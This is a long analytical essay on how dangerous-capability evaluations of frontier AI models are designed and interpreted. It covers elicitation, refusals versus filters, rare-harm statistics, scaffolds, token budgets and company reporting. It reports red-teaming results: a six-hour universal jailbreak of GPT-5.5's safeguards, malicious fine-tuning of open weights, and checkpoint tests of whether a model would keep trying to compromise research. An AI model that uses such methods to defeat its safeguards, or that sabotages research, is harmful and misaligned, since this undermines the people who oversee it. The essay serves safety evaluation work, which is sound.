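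Switching off refusals is appropriate when estimating the explanatory value. On a philosophical account that Carro and colleagues cite, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Even without refusals, evaluators can only estimate this value, because they cannot try every set-up. The best result they find may be well below the true maximum. It may also slightly overstate how well the winning scaffold performs, since the top score among many scaffolds is probably due partly to luck. Rerunning that scaffold would correct for the luck but would not reveal a better scaffold that nobody tried.

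### What high and low results permit

A low explanatory score limits the risk in deployment only if the test was at least as favourable to the harmful task as every set-up that occurs in deployment. Suppose the true chance of success in the test is 2%. If no deployment set-up is more favourable, the chance of success is at most 2% in each one and on average. But if even one set-up is more favourable, the test places no limit on the chance of success there.

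An evaluation can cover nearly all deployment set-ups and still miss most of the successful attacks. In the invented example, evaluators might test novices who get past the filter and find that 2% succeed. The test conditions are at least as favourable to the attacker as those in 99% of real attempts. But skilled criminals make the other 1% of attempts, succeed 40% of the time, and commit over two thirds of break-ins.

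A result can be high or low, and a test can be more or less favourable to the harmful task than deployment, which gives four cases:

| | High result | Low result |
|---|---|---|
| **Test at least as favourable as every deployment set-up** | The model can do the task in the test's conditions, but success in deployment may be much rarer | Success in deployment is no more likely than in the test |
| **Test less favourable than deployment** | Success in deployment is at least as likely as in the test | Success in deployment may be much more likely, so the result gives no reassurance |

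The institute's result belongs in the top left, at least if real attackers have no better scaffold. It justifies another run with defenders present, but not a claim that the model can steal from defended companies. If the model had taken the file from a well-defended network using obsolete hacking tools, the result would belong in the bottom left, and a company could not dismiss it by pointing out that the test was artificial.

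Alarming claims need evidence about fewer real set-ups than reassuring ones. Evaluators can show that somebody could cause harm with a model through a success in a test no more favourable than one real set-up, but to show that nobody could, they need a failure in a test at least as favourable as every real set-up. This difference comes from the claims themselves, so it does not mean that evaluators are biased towards alarm.

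Many real tests fit none of the four cases, because they combine conditions that raise the score, such as a missing filter, with conditions that lower it, such as a crude scaffold. A low score on such a test would not rule out greater success by criminals who get past the filter and have better tools, and a high score would not show what happens when the filter is on.

Even evaluators who remove every safeguard may struggle to outdo attackers. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a reassuring result about misuse requires evaluators to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses of the model. They suggest that evaluators could gain an advantage by using versions without safety training or by fine-tuning a model for dangerous skills. Evaluators lose that advantage if attackers steal the weights. They also think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match the resources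 and expertise of a state. A low result can therefore be good evidence about what amateurs could do with the model but poor evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do.

The result also covers only the tasks in the test. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), argues that failure on a substitute task is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for the real harm. Even if the model cannot break into the finance server, it might still steal the file by writing an email that persuades an accountant to send it. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about uplift studies, which are feasible only if they concentrate on a few routes to harm.

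Finally, an observed success rate only estimates the true chance of success. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a chance of success as high as 26% per attempt, since a model with that chance would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten failures, even under conditions extremely favourable to the model, are therefore weak evidence of safety when attackers can make thousands of attempts.

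### Why averages mislead about rare harm

Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The average success rate is then 0.05%, which looks negligible. But if people make 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. On average there would be five successes. Five stolen spreadsheets might be tolerable, but five releases of a dangerous virus would not be. An average success rate says little about risk without the number of attempts and the damage that one success can do.

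An ordinary test would probably miss the problem. Evaluators who made 200 attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes. They would need about 6,000 attempts without a success to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 1 in 2,000.

Real attempts do not all have the same chance of success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for n attempts with chances p₁ to pₙ:

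chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

A few attempts with high chances can dominate the result, and an average over ordinary users conceals them.

The calculation also assumes that each person's success is independent of the others'. At the other extreme, all 10,000 people might copy one method that works for everybody or for nobody. If the method has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working, the chance of any success is only 0.05%, but if it works, all 10,000 people succeed. The average number of successes is the same in both cases, though the risks are very different.

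Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training, without trying to trick the models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

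Scoring errors may explain some of these increases, because another model judged which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of completely safe requests at least once. The models are also much weaker than the best current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products. The general point does not depend on the percentages, because any nonzero chance of a harmful answer grows with repetition.

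Evaluators can estimate small chances without making millions of attempts. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then gave each harmful answer a weight equal to

probability that the original model gives the answer / probability that the altered model gives it.

Averaging these weights over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero, gives an estimate for the original model. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary repetition with 5% to 10% as many answers.

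Jones and colleagues instead forecast how risk grows with the number of requests. They estimated the chance that each request in a small set would produce dangerous information, measured how quickly the highest chances rose as the set grew, and extended the trend to larger sets. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the right answer. That accuracy is useful for planning, but it could leave a developer unsure whether to expect one success or ten. The forecasts also assumed that test and deployment requests came from the same source, and that the people making them did not adapt.

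### Attackers choose their conditions

That last assumption is the weakest part of the comparison with medicine. Unlike patients taking a drug, attackers look for the circumstances in which a model will do the most damage, and they tell each other what they find. They abandon methods that fail and copy those that work, so the shares in the pragmatic formula depend on the success rates.

If the skilled criminals in the invented example published their method, and a fifth of all attempts then used it equally well, the average success rate would rise from about 0.6% to at least 8%, even though the model had not changed. The developer might block the method a day later and bring the rate back down. A pragmatic value for misuse therefore describes a particular period, and the actual rate can later rise above it or fall below it.

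A better figure for planning combines the two kinds of evaluation:

misuse value = the sum, over all actors, of (share of attempts by that actor) × (the highest S that actor can reach).

This formula takes the best set-up available to each actor and averages only across actors. It assumes that a novice with a public account uses the best tricks novices can obtain, and that a criminal group has already searched for a good scaffold. This is somewhat pessimistic, because some actors won't find their best option. But it is less pessimistic than a single maximum across all actors, which would assume that a teenager has the same set-up as an intelligence agency.

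Evaluators cannot recruit real attackers, so they have to estimate these values with substitutes. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers use students, professionals and subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. They add that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, while uplift studies mainly measure average effects. A study of a hundred biology students may estimate the average student's improvement well but include nobody who resembles the attacker of concern.

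### Repeatable tests of changing models

AI evaluators have a large advantage over medical researchers because they can repeat a test on the same model. A doctor cannot return a patient to last month's condition and try another treatment, so medical researchers need large randomised groups. The institute can restart the same model variant on an identical copy of the network and add defenders, changing nothing else. Comparing the results with and without defenders directly measures how much their absence mattered, although the institute still needs repeated attempts because a model's actions vary by chance.

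Attackers have the same advantage. One person with enough money could run thousands of copies of a model, so the 10,000 attempts in the earlier calculation do not require 10,000 criminals. In that case, safeguards that limit each account's use may matter more than a small reduction in the success rate.

Human uplift studies are much harder to repeat. People learn from their first attempt, so researchers who want to test another model have to recruit a new group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and some ran for months.

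A model can change during that time, whereas spironolactone was the same chemical in Tayside as it had been in the RALES trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while keeping the same name, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, those with access to the model no longer all receive the same treatment.

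Users also improve with practice, so a novice who gets little from a model today may get much more after six months. Another interviewee complained that researchers often confuse how well people can use AI now with how well they could use a newly released model over the next few years. Release decisions usually depend on the longer period, particularly when a developer publishes the weights and cannot take them back. For those decisions, "every deployment set-up" in the table of four cases must include future ones. A low result from a test with December's best scaffold no longer gives an upper bound on the risk once attackers have a better one.

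## Which version of the model should be tested?

Training a model produces a series of checkpoints. A developer may use a late checkpoint to make a version that rarely refuses requests, a filtered product for the public, and a less restricted product for approved customers. Suppose the institute in the office-network example could test any of the six versions below. Testing each one would give good evidence for some claims and poor evidence for others.

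| Version | What a test of it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | A warning that the finished model will probably have a skill | Reassurance about a finished model that had more training |
| Release candidate, the model the developer expects to launch | Comparisons with earlier models, and claims about how the new one tends to behave | Claims about the launched product, if the developer changes it after the test |
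| Version trained not to refuse | What the model can do for someone who has overcome its refusals | How often the public product would help an attacker |
| Model with filters off | How well the model's own refusals hold up without other protection | What the model could do if it stopped refusing |
| Full product with safeguards | What people of a given skill can get from the product today | What would happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights |
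| Version fine-tuned by an outsider | What attackers with the weights could achieve with similar effort | A limit on what better-equipped attackers could achieve |

### Early checkpoints and release candidates

Evaluators often have to start before the developer has finished the model. METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day Anthropic announced the model, but its observations date from September 23, 47 days earlier. METR had tested a snapshot that it called "Model 3 Early" in a later report on Anthropic. The name suggests that customers received a different version.

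The gap affects METR's conclusions differently. METR believed that the model was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. If Anthropic improved the model after September, that conclusion still holds and may understate the difference. METR also thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Further training could make that conclusion false, and the chance of this depends largely on how far short the September snapshot fell. A model that could do a tenth of the work in September was probably still far from doing all of it in November, but one that could do nine tenths might not have been.

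Differences between checkpoints also confused the public argument about Claude Mythos Preview. Some people said it was not notably better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to which version people had in mind. Some benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

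AISI also tested two versions of Mythos Preview. On a simulated attack on a company network, the earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That difference alone is weak evidence, because two versions that each had a 45% chance of success would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But AISI also reports that the newer version completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

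Early checkpoints can also look worse than the finished model, particularly in tests of tendencies, since developers use the last stages of training partly to correct bad behaviour. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum post, summarises Anthropic's tests of whether a model would continue an attempt to compromise research. It gives a rate of 12% for an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview and 7% for a later one. A critic who quotes the 12% as the released model's rate would overstate the problem, although even 7% is higher than the 3% for Opus 4.6.

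Testing the release candidate avoids most of these difficulties, but a developer that waits for it must either delay the launch or give evaluators very little time. Early testing also reveals problems while the developer can still fix them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a reasonable compromise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to 9, two weeks before OpenAI published the card. The checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model", so SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on that model and report any differences.

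### Removing refusals and removing filters

Refusals and filters are different safeguards, and evaluators who remove one may still face the other. Developers train refusals into the model itself, while filters are separate programs that inspect requests and answers as they pass through the developer's servers. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off, but the model still refused so often in one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions.

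One remedy is to calculate how much the refusals could change the score. For a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports both the ordinary score and the score with every refusal counted as correct. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and refuses 15. Its score without refusals would be between 60% and 75%. The model would therefore fall below an 80% threshold for concern, but it could score above or below a 70% threshold.

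This works well for short questions but badly for long tasks. If the model in the office example refuses at the second of thirty steps, counting the attempt as a successful theft would make the upper figure almost meaningless.

The other remedy is to test a version trained not to refuse, which some developers call "helpful-only". OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a checkpoint representative of the launch model and another with reduced refusals. When CAISI's staff explored GPT-5.5's hacking skills, they used the first and switched to the second when they met a refusal. Ordinary customers can't do this, so the results do not describe normal use. They reasonably approximate what an attacker could do by finding a way around each refusal, though they may slightly overstate it, since real attackers would lose time.

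A helpful-only version can differ from the launch model in more than its refusals, however. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so refusals are not a separate layer that developers can remove. Training a model to comply could also make it better or worse at the task. To check for this, evaluators can give both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as repairing the office network instead of breaking into it. If the two versions do equally well at repairs but only the helpful-only version steals the file, refusals are the likely reason for the difference. If the helpful-only version is worse at repairs, a failure to steal the file is less reassuring.

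Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports both kinds of test. In a simulated campaign of covert political influence, a helpful-only variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. This is evidence about what Opus 5.5 could do for someone who had defeated its safety training. In separate tests of the model as an agent, Anthropic left out the extra safeguards it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those results show a weakness in the model's training, but they do not establish how many malicious requests would succeed against the product.

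### GPT-5.5 and the safeguards that nobody could recheck

Claims about a product's safeguards need a test of the safeguards the product will have. This proved difficult with GPT-5.5. Before the April 2026 launch, AISI looked for ways around the model's protections against malicious hacking. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats safeguards across many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including requests in which the model acted over several steps.

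OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it supplied to AISI had a configuration issue, so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards were effective. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card.

AISI's finding still shows that skilled people could defeat an earlier set of safeguards in less than a working day. It does not show that they could do the same to the launched product, or that OpenAI's changes worked. The evidence therefore does not support claims that GPT-5.5 launched with a known vulnerability or that AISI had checked the changes.

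OpenAI also reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks that outside testers found in separate campaigns. That is encouraging, but blocking known techniques is easier than resisting new ones, and the institute's six hours of work suggest that new ones were not very hard to find. A new attempt by the same experts against the final configuration would have been much stronger evidence.

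The issue did not affect AISI's measurements of GPT-5.5's hacking skills, which did not depend on whether the new safeguards worked, so it would be wrong to dismiss all of the institute's results because of it. To catch some faults of this kind early, evaluators could begin by sending the supplied version a few requests that the launch safeguards should block and a few that they should allow. If the answers differ from what the developer expects, the two sides can correct the set-up before anyone spends days attacking it.

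### Reporting results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report both what a model can do before safeguards are applied and how well the safeguards work. A model may seem safe only because it lacks dangerous skills, and if its developer never tests the safeguards, nobody learns whether they are too weak for a more capable successor. If the developer tests only the protected model, nobody knows how much harm could follow when the safeguards fail.

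They illustrated this with four models that are now out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
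|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Grouping the models by knowledge score alone would put GPT-4o and o1 together, although one complied much more often. If we used only compliance rates, o1 would be grouped with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more and would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights. Bowen and colleagues chose their cut-offs for concern arbitrarily and did not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation, but it does show that neither measure can replace the other. In 2025 they found that most companies reported only one kind of result. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's on Opus 5.5 include both kinds, though not for every danger.

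A possible objection is that evaluators should analyse the deployed configuration, because products, not laboratory checkpoints, harm people. Lin partly supports this view by asking that any description of a model's capabilities specify the system around it. In OpenAI's tests of biological safeguards for GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model itself to fail, but a separate program that checks answers recognised the important failures, and the final configuration blocked the verified high-severity ones. Someone who read only about the model would overestimate the product's risk.

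The objection holds for claims about the public product at a particular time. It is a much weaker reason to stop testing models without safeguards, because safeguards can fail suddenly while the model's skills remain. Developers also rarely deploy just one configuration. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair likewise describes two configurations with different levels of safeguards. A test without Fable's cyber filters may therefore represent Mythos quite realistically.

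Multiplying the two results is risky. Suppose the model steals the file in 60% of attempts without safeguards, and attackers get past the safeguards in half of theirs. Multiplying gives 30%, but an attacker may have to disguise the request so heavily that the model often fails at the task. If the model succeeds in only 20% of the attempts that get through, the real rate is 10%. The multiplied figure can also be too low, because the attackers who defeat the safeguards may be the ones who are best at using the model. Developers who want a figure for the model with its safeguards therefore need some tests in which the same person has to get past the safeguards and complete the task.

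### Weights that anyone can alter

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a test of the full product with safeguards represents only the users who leave those safeguards in place. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to anticipate the users who would remove the safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

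The researchers first trained the larger model to comply with harmful requests. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to make it as capable as they could in two fields. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. For cybersecurity, it practised "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find hidden text. The researchers called this process malicious fine-tuning.

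The altered models performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of capability in both fields. At most, gpt-oss added slightly to the biological capabilities available from other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these findings when deciding to publish the weights.

METR and other outside experts reviewed the method but did not run the tests themselves. OpenAI reports in its gpt-oss model card that the whole group made 22 recommendations and that the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. OpenAI added training data on correcting failed laboratory procedures, introduced a test of that skill using unpublished material, and updated an old virology test. It also clarified its assumptions about attackers. It declined to run every evaluation with a stronger scaffold (one that makes many attempts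 and keeps the best) because it expected little benefit. It also kept a test of published laboratory procedures, although reviewers thought the test might give false reassurance.

The refusal to extend the scaffold matters most for the conclusion, because OpenAI wanted to estimate the worst case and leaving out any better method could make the estimate too low. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary criminals in 2025 than about states or later attackers.

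The comparison with other open models supports the narrower claim that, if equally useful weights were already available, gpt-oss gave attackers little new, whatever the true worst case was. This does not show that either set of weights is safe. The claim also depends on how well the researchers drew out the other models' abilities. If they trained gpt-oss hard but tested a rival with less effort, they could overstate what gpt-oss added, or understate it if they put more effort into the rival.

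### When a changed model needs a fresh test

Repeating every test after every change would be very expensive, so evaluators sometimes judge a new model by how much it differs from one they have already assessed. METR did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously found that further gradual development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models escaping human control and copying themselves. METR then judged the new model to be a small step, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". Affordances are what a system allows a model to do, such as use the internet.

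METR also measured the step, estimating that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 162 minutes. The plausible range was 75 to 350 minutes. A measurement this imprecise could miss a considerable improvement, so METR's judgement relied heavily on knowing what OpenAI had changed. An evaluator without that information would have a much weaker case for skipping a full test.

Small gains can also add up. For one test of biochemistry knowledge, OpenAI decided in advance that a rise of 30 percentage points between models would call for further investigation. GPT-5.5 gained only 1.35 points over its predecessor. But six successive models could each gain 6 points, for a total of 36, without triggering the rule. It would be safer to compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be the last one on sale.

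Some changes involve no training. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses more computing in parallel. OpenAI generally treats results for one as good evidence about the other, but tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risk. In the biochemistry test, Pro gained 8.29 points over the same predecessor. In the test of practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.67%, just above the expert level of 80%, while the ordinary version scored below it, so a developer that relied on the ordinary version's score would not have known that Pro had passed the expert level.

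Whether a change calls for a new test therefore depends on the claim. More training or computing usually doesn't invalidate a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, but it can invalidate a finding that the model lacks one. New filters don't affect measurements of the unprotected model, but they make old measurements of the safeguards obsolete, as they did for GPT-5.5. Relaxing filters has the same effect, and developers have good reasons to relax them. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 with a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it worked on making its filters block fewer harmless requests. Once Anthropic narrows that margin, the launch results will no longer show how well the safeguards work, even if the weights haven't changed.

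## How much skill, tooling and computing should the test supply?

After evaluators choose which version of a model to test, they must decide how much help to give it. The same model may fail with a vague instruction and no tools, then succeed after an engineer spends a week on its scaffold. Critics can therefore dispute almost any score by saying the evaluators should have given the model more help or less.

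### How help changes a score

Suppose the institute first tests the model on its office network without a scaffold. The model can only write text, so it scores zero. Engineers then give it a command line. The model starts exploring but gives up at the first error. They write a new prompt telling it to divide the job into parts and to try another route when one fails, and it gets further.

The next obstacle is the length of the task. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. After hours of work, the record of what the model has done no longer fits. Many scaffolds deal with this through compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The engineers can then raise the token budget, the total number of tokens the model may use before the test ends. A larger budget lets the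 model reason for longer before each step, check its work and recover from mistakes.

The engineers can also build a more complex scaffold, in which one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third checks the results. Finally, they can fine-tune the model on records of its own successful attempts at similar tasks. Of all these kinds of help, only fine-tuning changes the model itself.

### Ten attempts at a difficult task

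Suppose that after all this work the model gets the file in 10% of single attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

The same model would therefore score about 65% on a test that allows ten attempts and 10% on a test that allows one.

The higher success rate from repeated attempts matters only to someone who can recognise a success. A thief can see whether the file has arrived, but a novice who gets ten laboratory procedures from a model, only one of them sound, may be unable to tell which it is and would have a 10% chance of picking it at random. The attempts also have to be independent. If the model always breaks into one network in ten and never into the other nine, repeated attempts add nothing.

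Attackers must also be able to start again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from targets where earlier attempts affect later ones, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. On a live office network, one clumsy attempt might alert the staff, so the 10% chance of success on a single attempt would be the better estimate. The criminals could still attack ten similar companies once each. Each company would face a 10% risk, but if the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one company lost its file would be 65%.

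Evaluators often report this kind of score as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. They usually run more than k attempts and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (ways to pick k failures) / (ways to pick any k attempts).

If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, 36 of the 66 possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 36/66, or about 45%.

### What larger budgets buy

Until late 2025, evaluators could usually limit a model's tokens or turns without much effect on the results, because models soon got stuck. That has changed for cyber tasks, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI and the AI security company Irregular ran recent models on their private tasks with far higher limits than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only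 when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a little over 5 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5 points after that another 100 million. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

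AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI mentions elsewhere that the longest task in this suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours.

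Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks with similar, deliberately simple methods. On the five sets unrelated to hacking, they measured how much models gained when the budget rose above the usual published limit:

| Task set | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
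|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

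The small gains on the two software sets are unsurprising because their usual limits were already high. More surprisingly, the models did hardly any better on HealthBench with about 600 times as many tokens. But all ten models tested on AISI's narrow hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. McFadyen and colleagues' results support this. When they let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose by 25.2 points if the models were told after each answer whether it was right, but by only 9.3 points if they were not. Feedback is therefore another kind of help, and evaluators should supply it only if the attacker would have it too. Someone writing a program gets feedback in seconds, but someone growing a virus may wait weeks,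 so cyber tests are a poor guide to how much computing budgets matter in biology. A working group described by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) plans to study how elicitation and scaffolding affect scores on biology evaluations.

There is also evidence that extra computing eventually stops helping. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a plateau for models from every release period it examined. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of another's computing needs about 25 times as much computing when it runs to match it. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may come from the scaffold rather than the model.

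### What better scaffolds buy

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues studied how much an attacker could improve an AI agent without outside help. They ran a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% of them in single attempts. The researchers then allowed more attempts and longer runs, had the model rewrite its prompts after each failure, fine-tuned it on its own successes, and let it redesign its scaffold.

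The best of these methods, rewriting the prompt after each failure, raised the success rate by more than 40%, to above 80%, with less than $36 of computing. However, it requires a target that the attacker can reset. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful examples also helped, though longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so making many attempts helped less. The model is weak by current standards and the challenges were easy, so the percentages don't transfer to today's products. The low price is the more lasting finding, because almost any attacker can afford these improvements.

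*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using everyday tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another had separate roles for planning, acting and checking, and the third wrote a complete plan before starting. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and 14 points higher when those attempts counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points.

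Starace preregistered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support it. One flaw is that the simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds, in which the ranking of models stayed stable even though their scores were hard to predict. A claim that one model is better than another may therefore still hold after a change of scaffold, even when a claim about how good either one is does not.

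### Too much help

Elicitation can correct a score, but it can also inflate it. If the institute's engineers rewrite the prompt each time they see the model fail on their network, the final prompt may contain hints about that network that no attacker would have. Statisticians call this problem overfitting. The guidance on it in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for evaluators to record each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

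AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the same problem. Researchers choose a baseline, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a small pilot. They keep information about the scored tasks out of the material they use for tuning. They also look for obvious failures, such as a model misusing a tool, and fix them before concluding that the model lacks a skill. AISI's researchers report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures.

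The checklist makes elicitation easier to repeat and compare, but it can't show that the evaluators found the best method. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts of its guidance as provisional.

### Stein-Perlman's critique of the companies

Weak elicitation was one of Stein-Perlman's two complaints in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

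Some of these examples are more damaging than others. If Google DeepMind's scores were success rates on one task, eight independent attempts alone would raise 0.15 to 0.73, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that its scaffold was poor. Stein-Perlman argued that allowing several attempts is the fairer measure for research, because people can often pick the best of several outputs. The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores is stronger evidence of weak elicitation, though Anthropic had warned that the two sets were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman described the examples as cherry-picked, because the companies had published too little for a systematic check.

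The other half of the complaint was that companies did not explain why their results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why this fell short of its threshold for high risk. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons but mostly left unclear what those thresholds meant. This half of the complaint is more serious because readers can check it against the published reports, and it would hold even if the companies' elicitation had been perfect.

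No commenter on the post claimed to speak for a company. One reader supported the charge because they had used Claude Sonnet 4 to find previously unknown software flaws. Another thought under-elicitation mattered less than Stein-Perlman believed, because the tests left out the long-term memory that real work requires and so made models look more useful than they were.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had already offered a partial defence of secrecy. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) would make the main findings and limitations of biological tests public, but share full threat models, detailed methods and descriptions of model enhancements only within trusted networks. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a scaffold's design, but a much weaker reason to withhold the score that would have caused concern.

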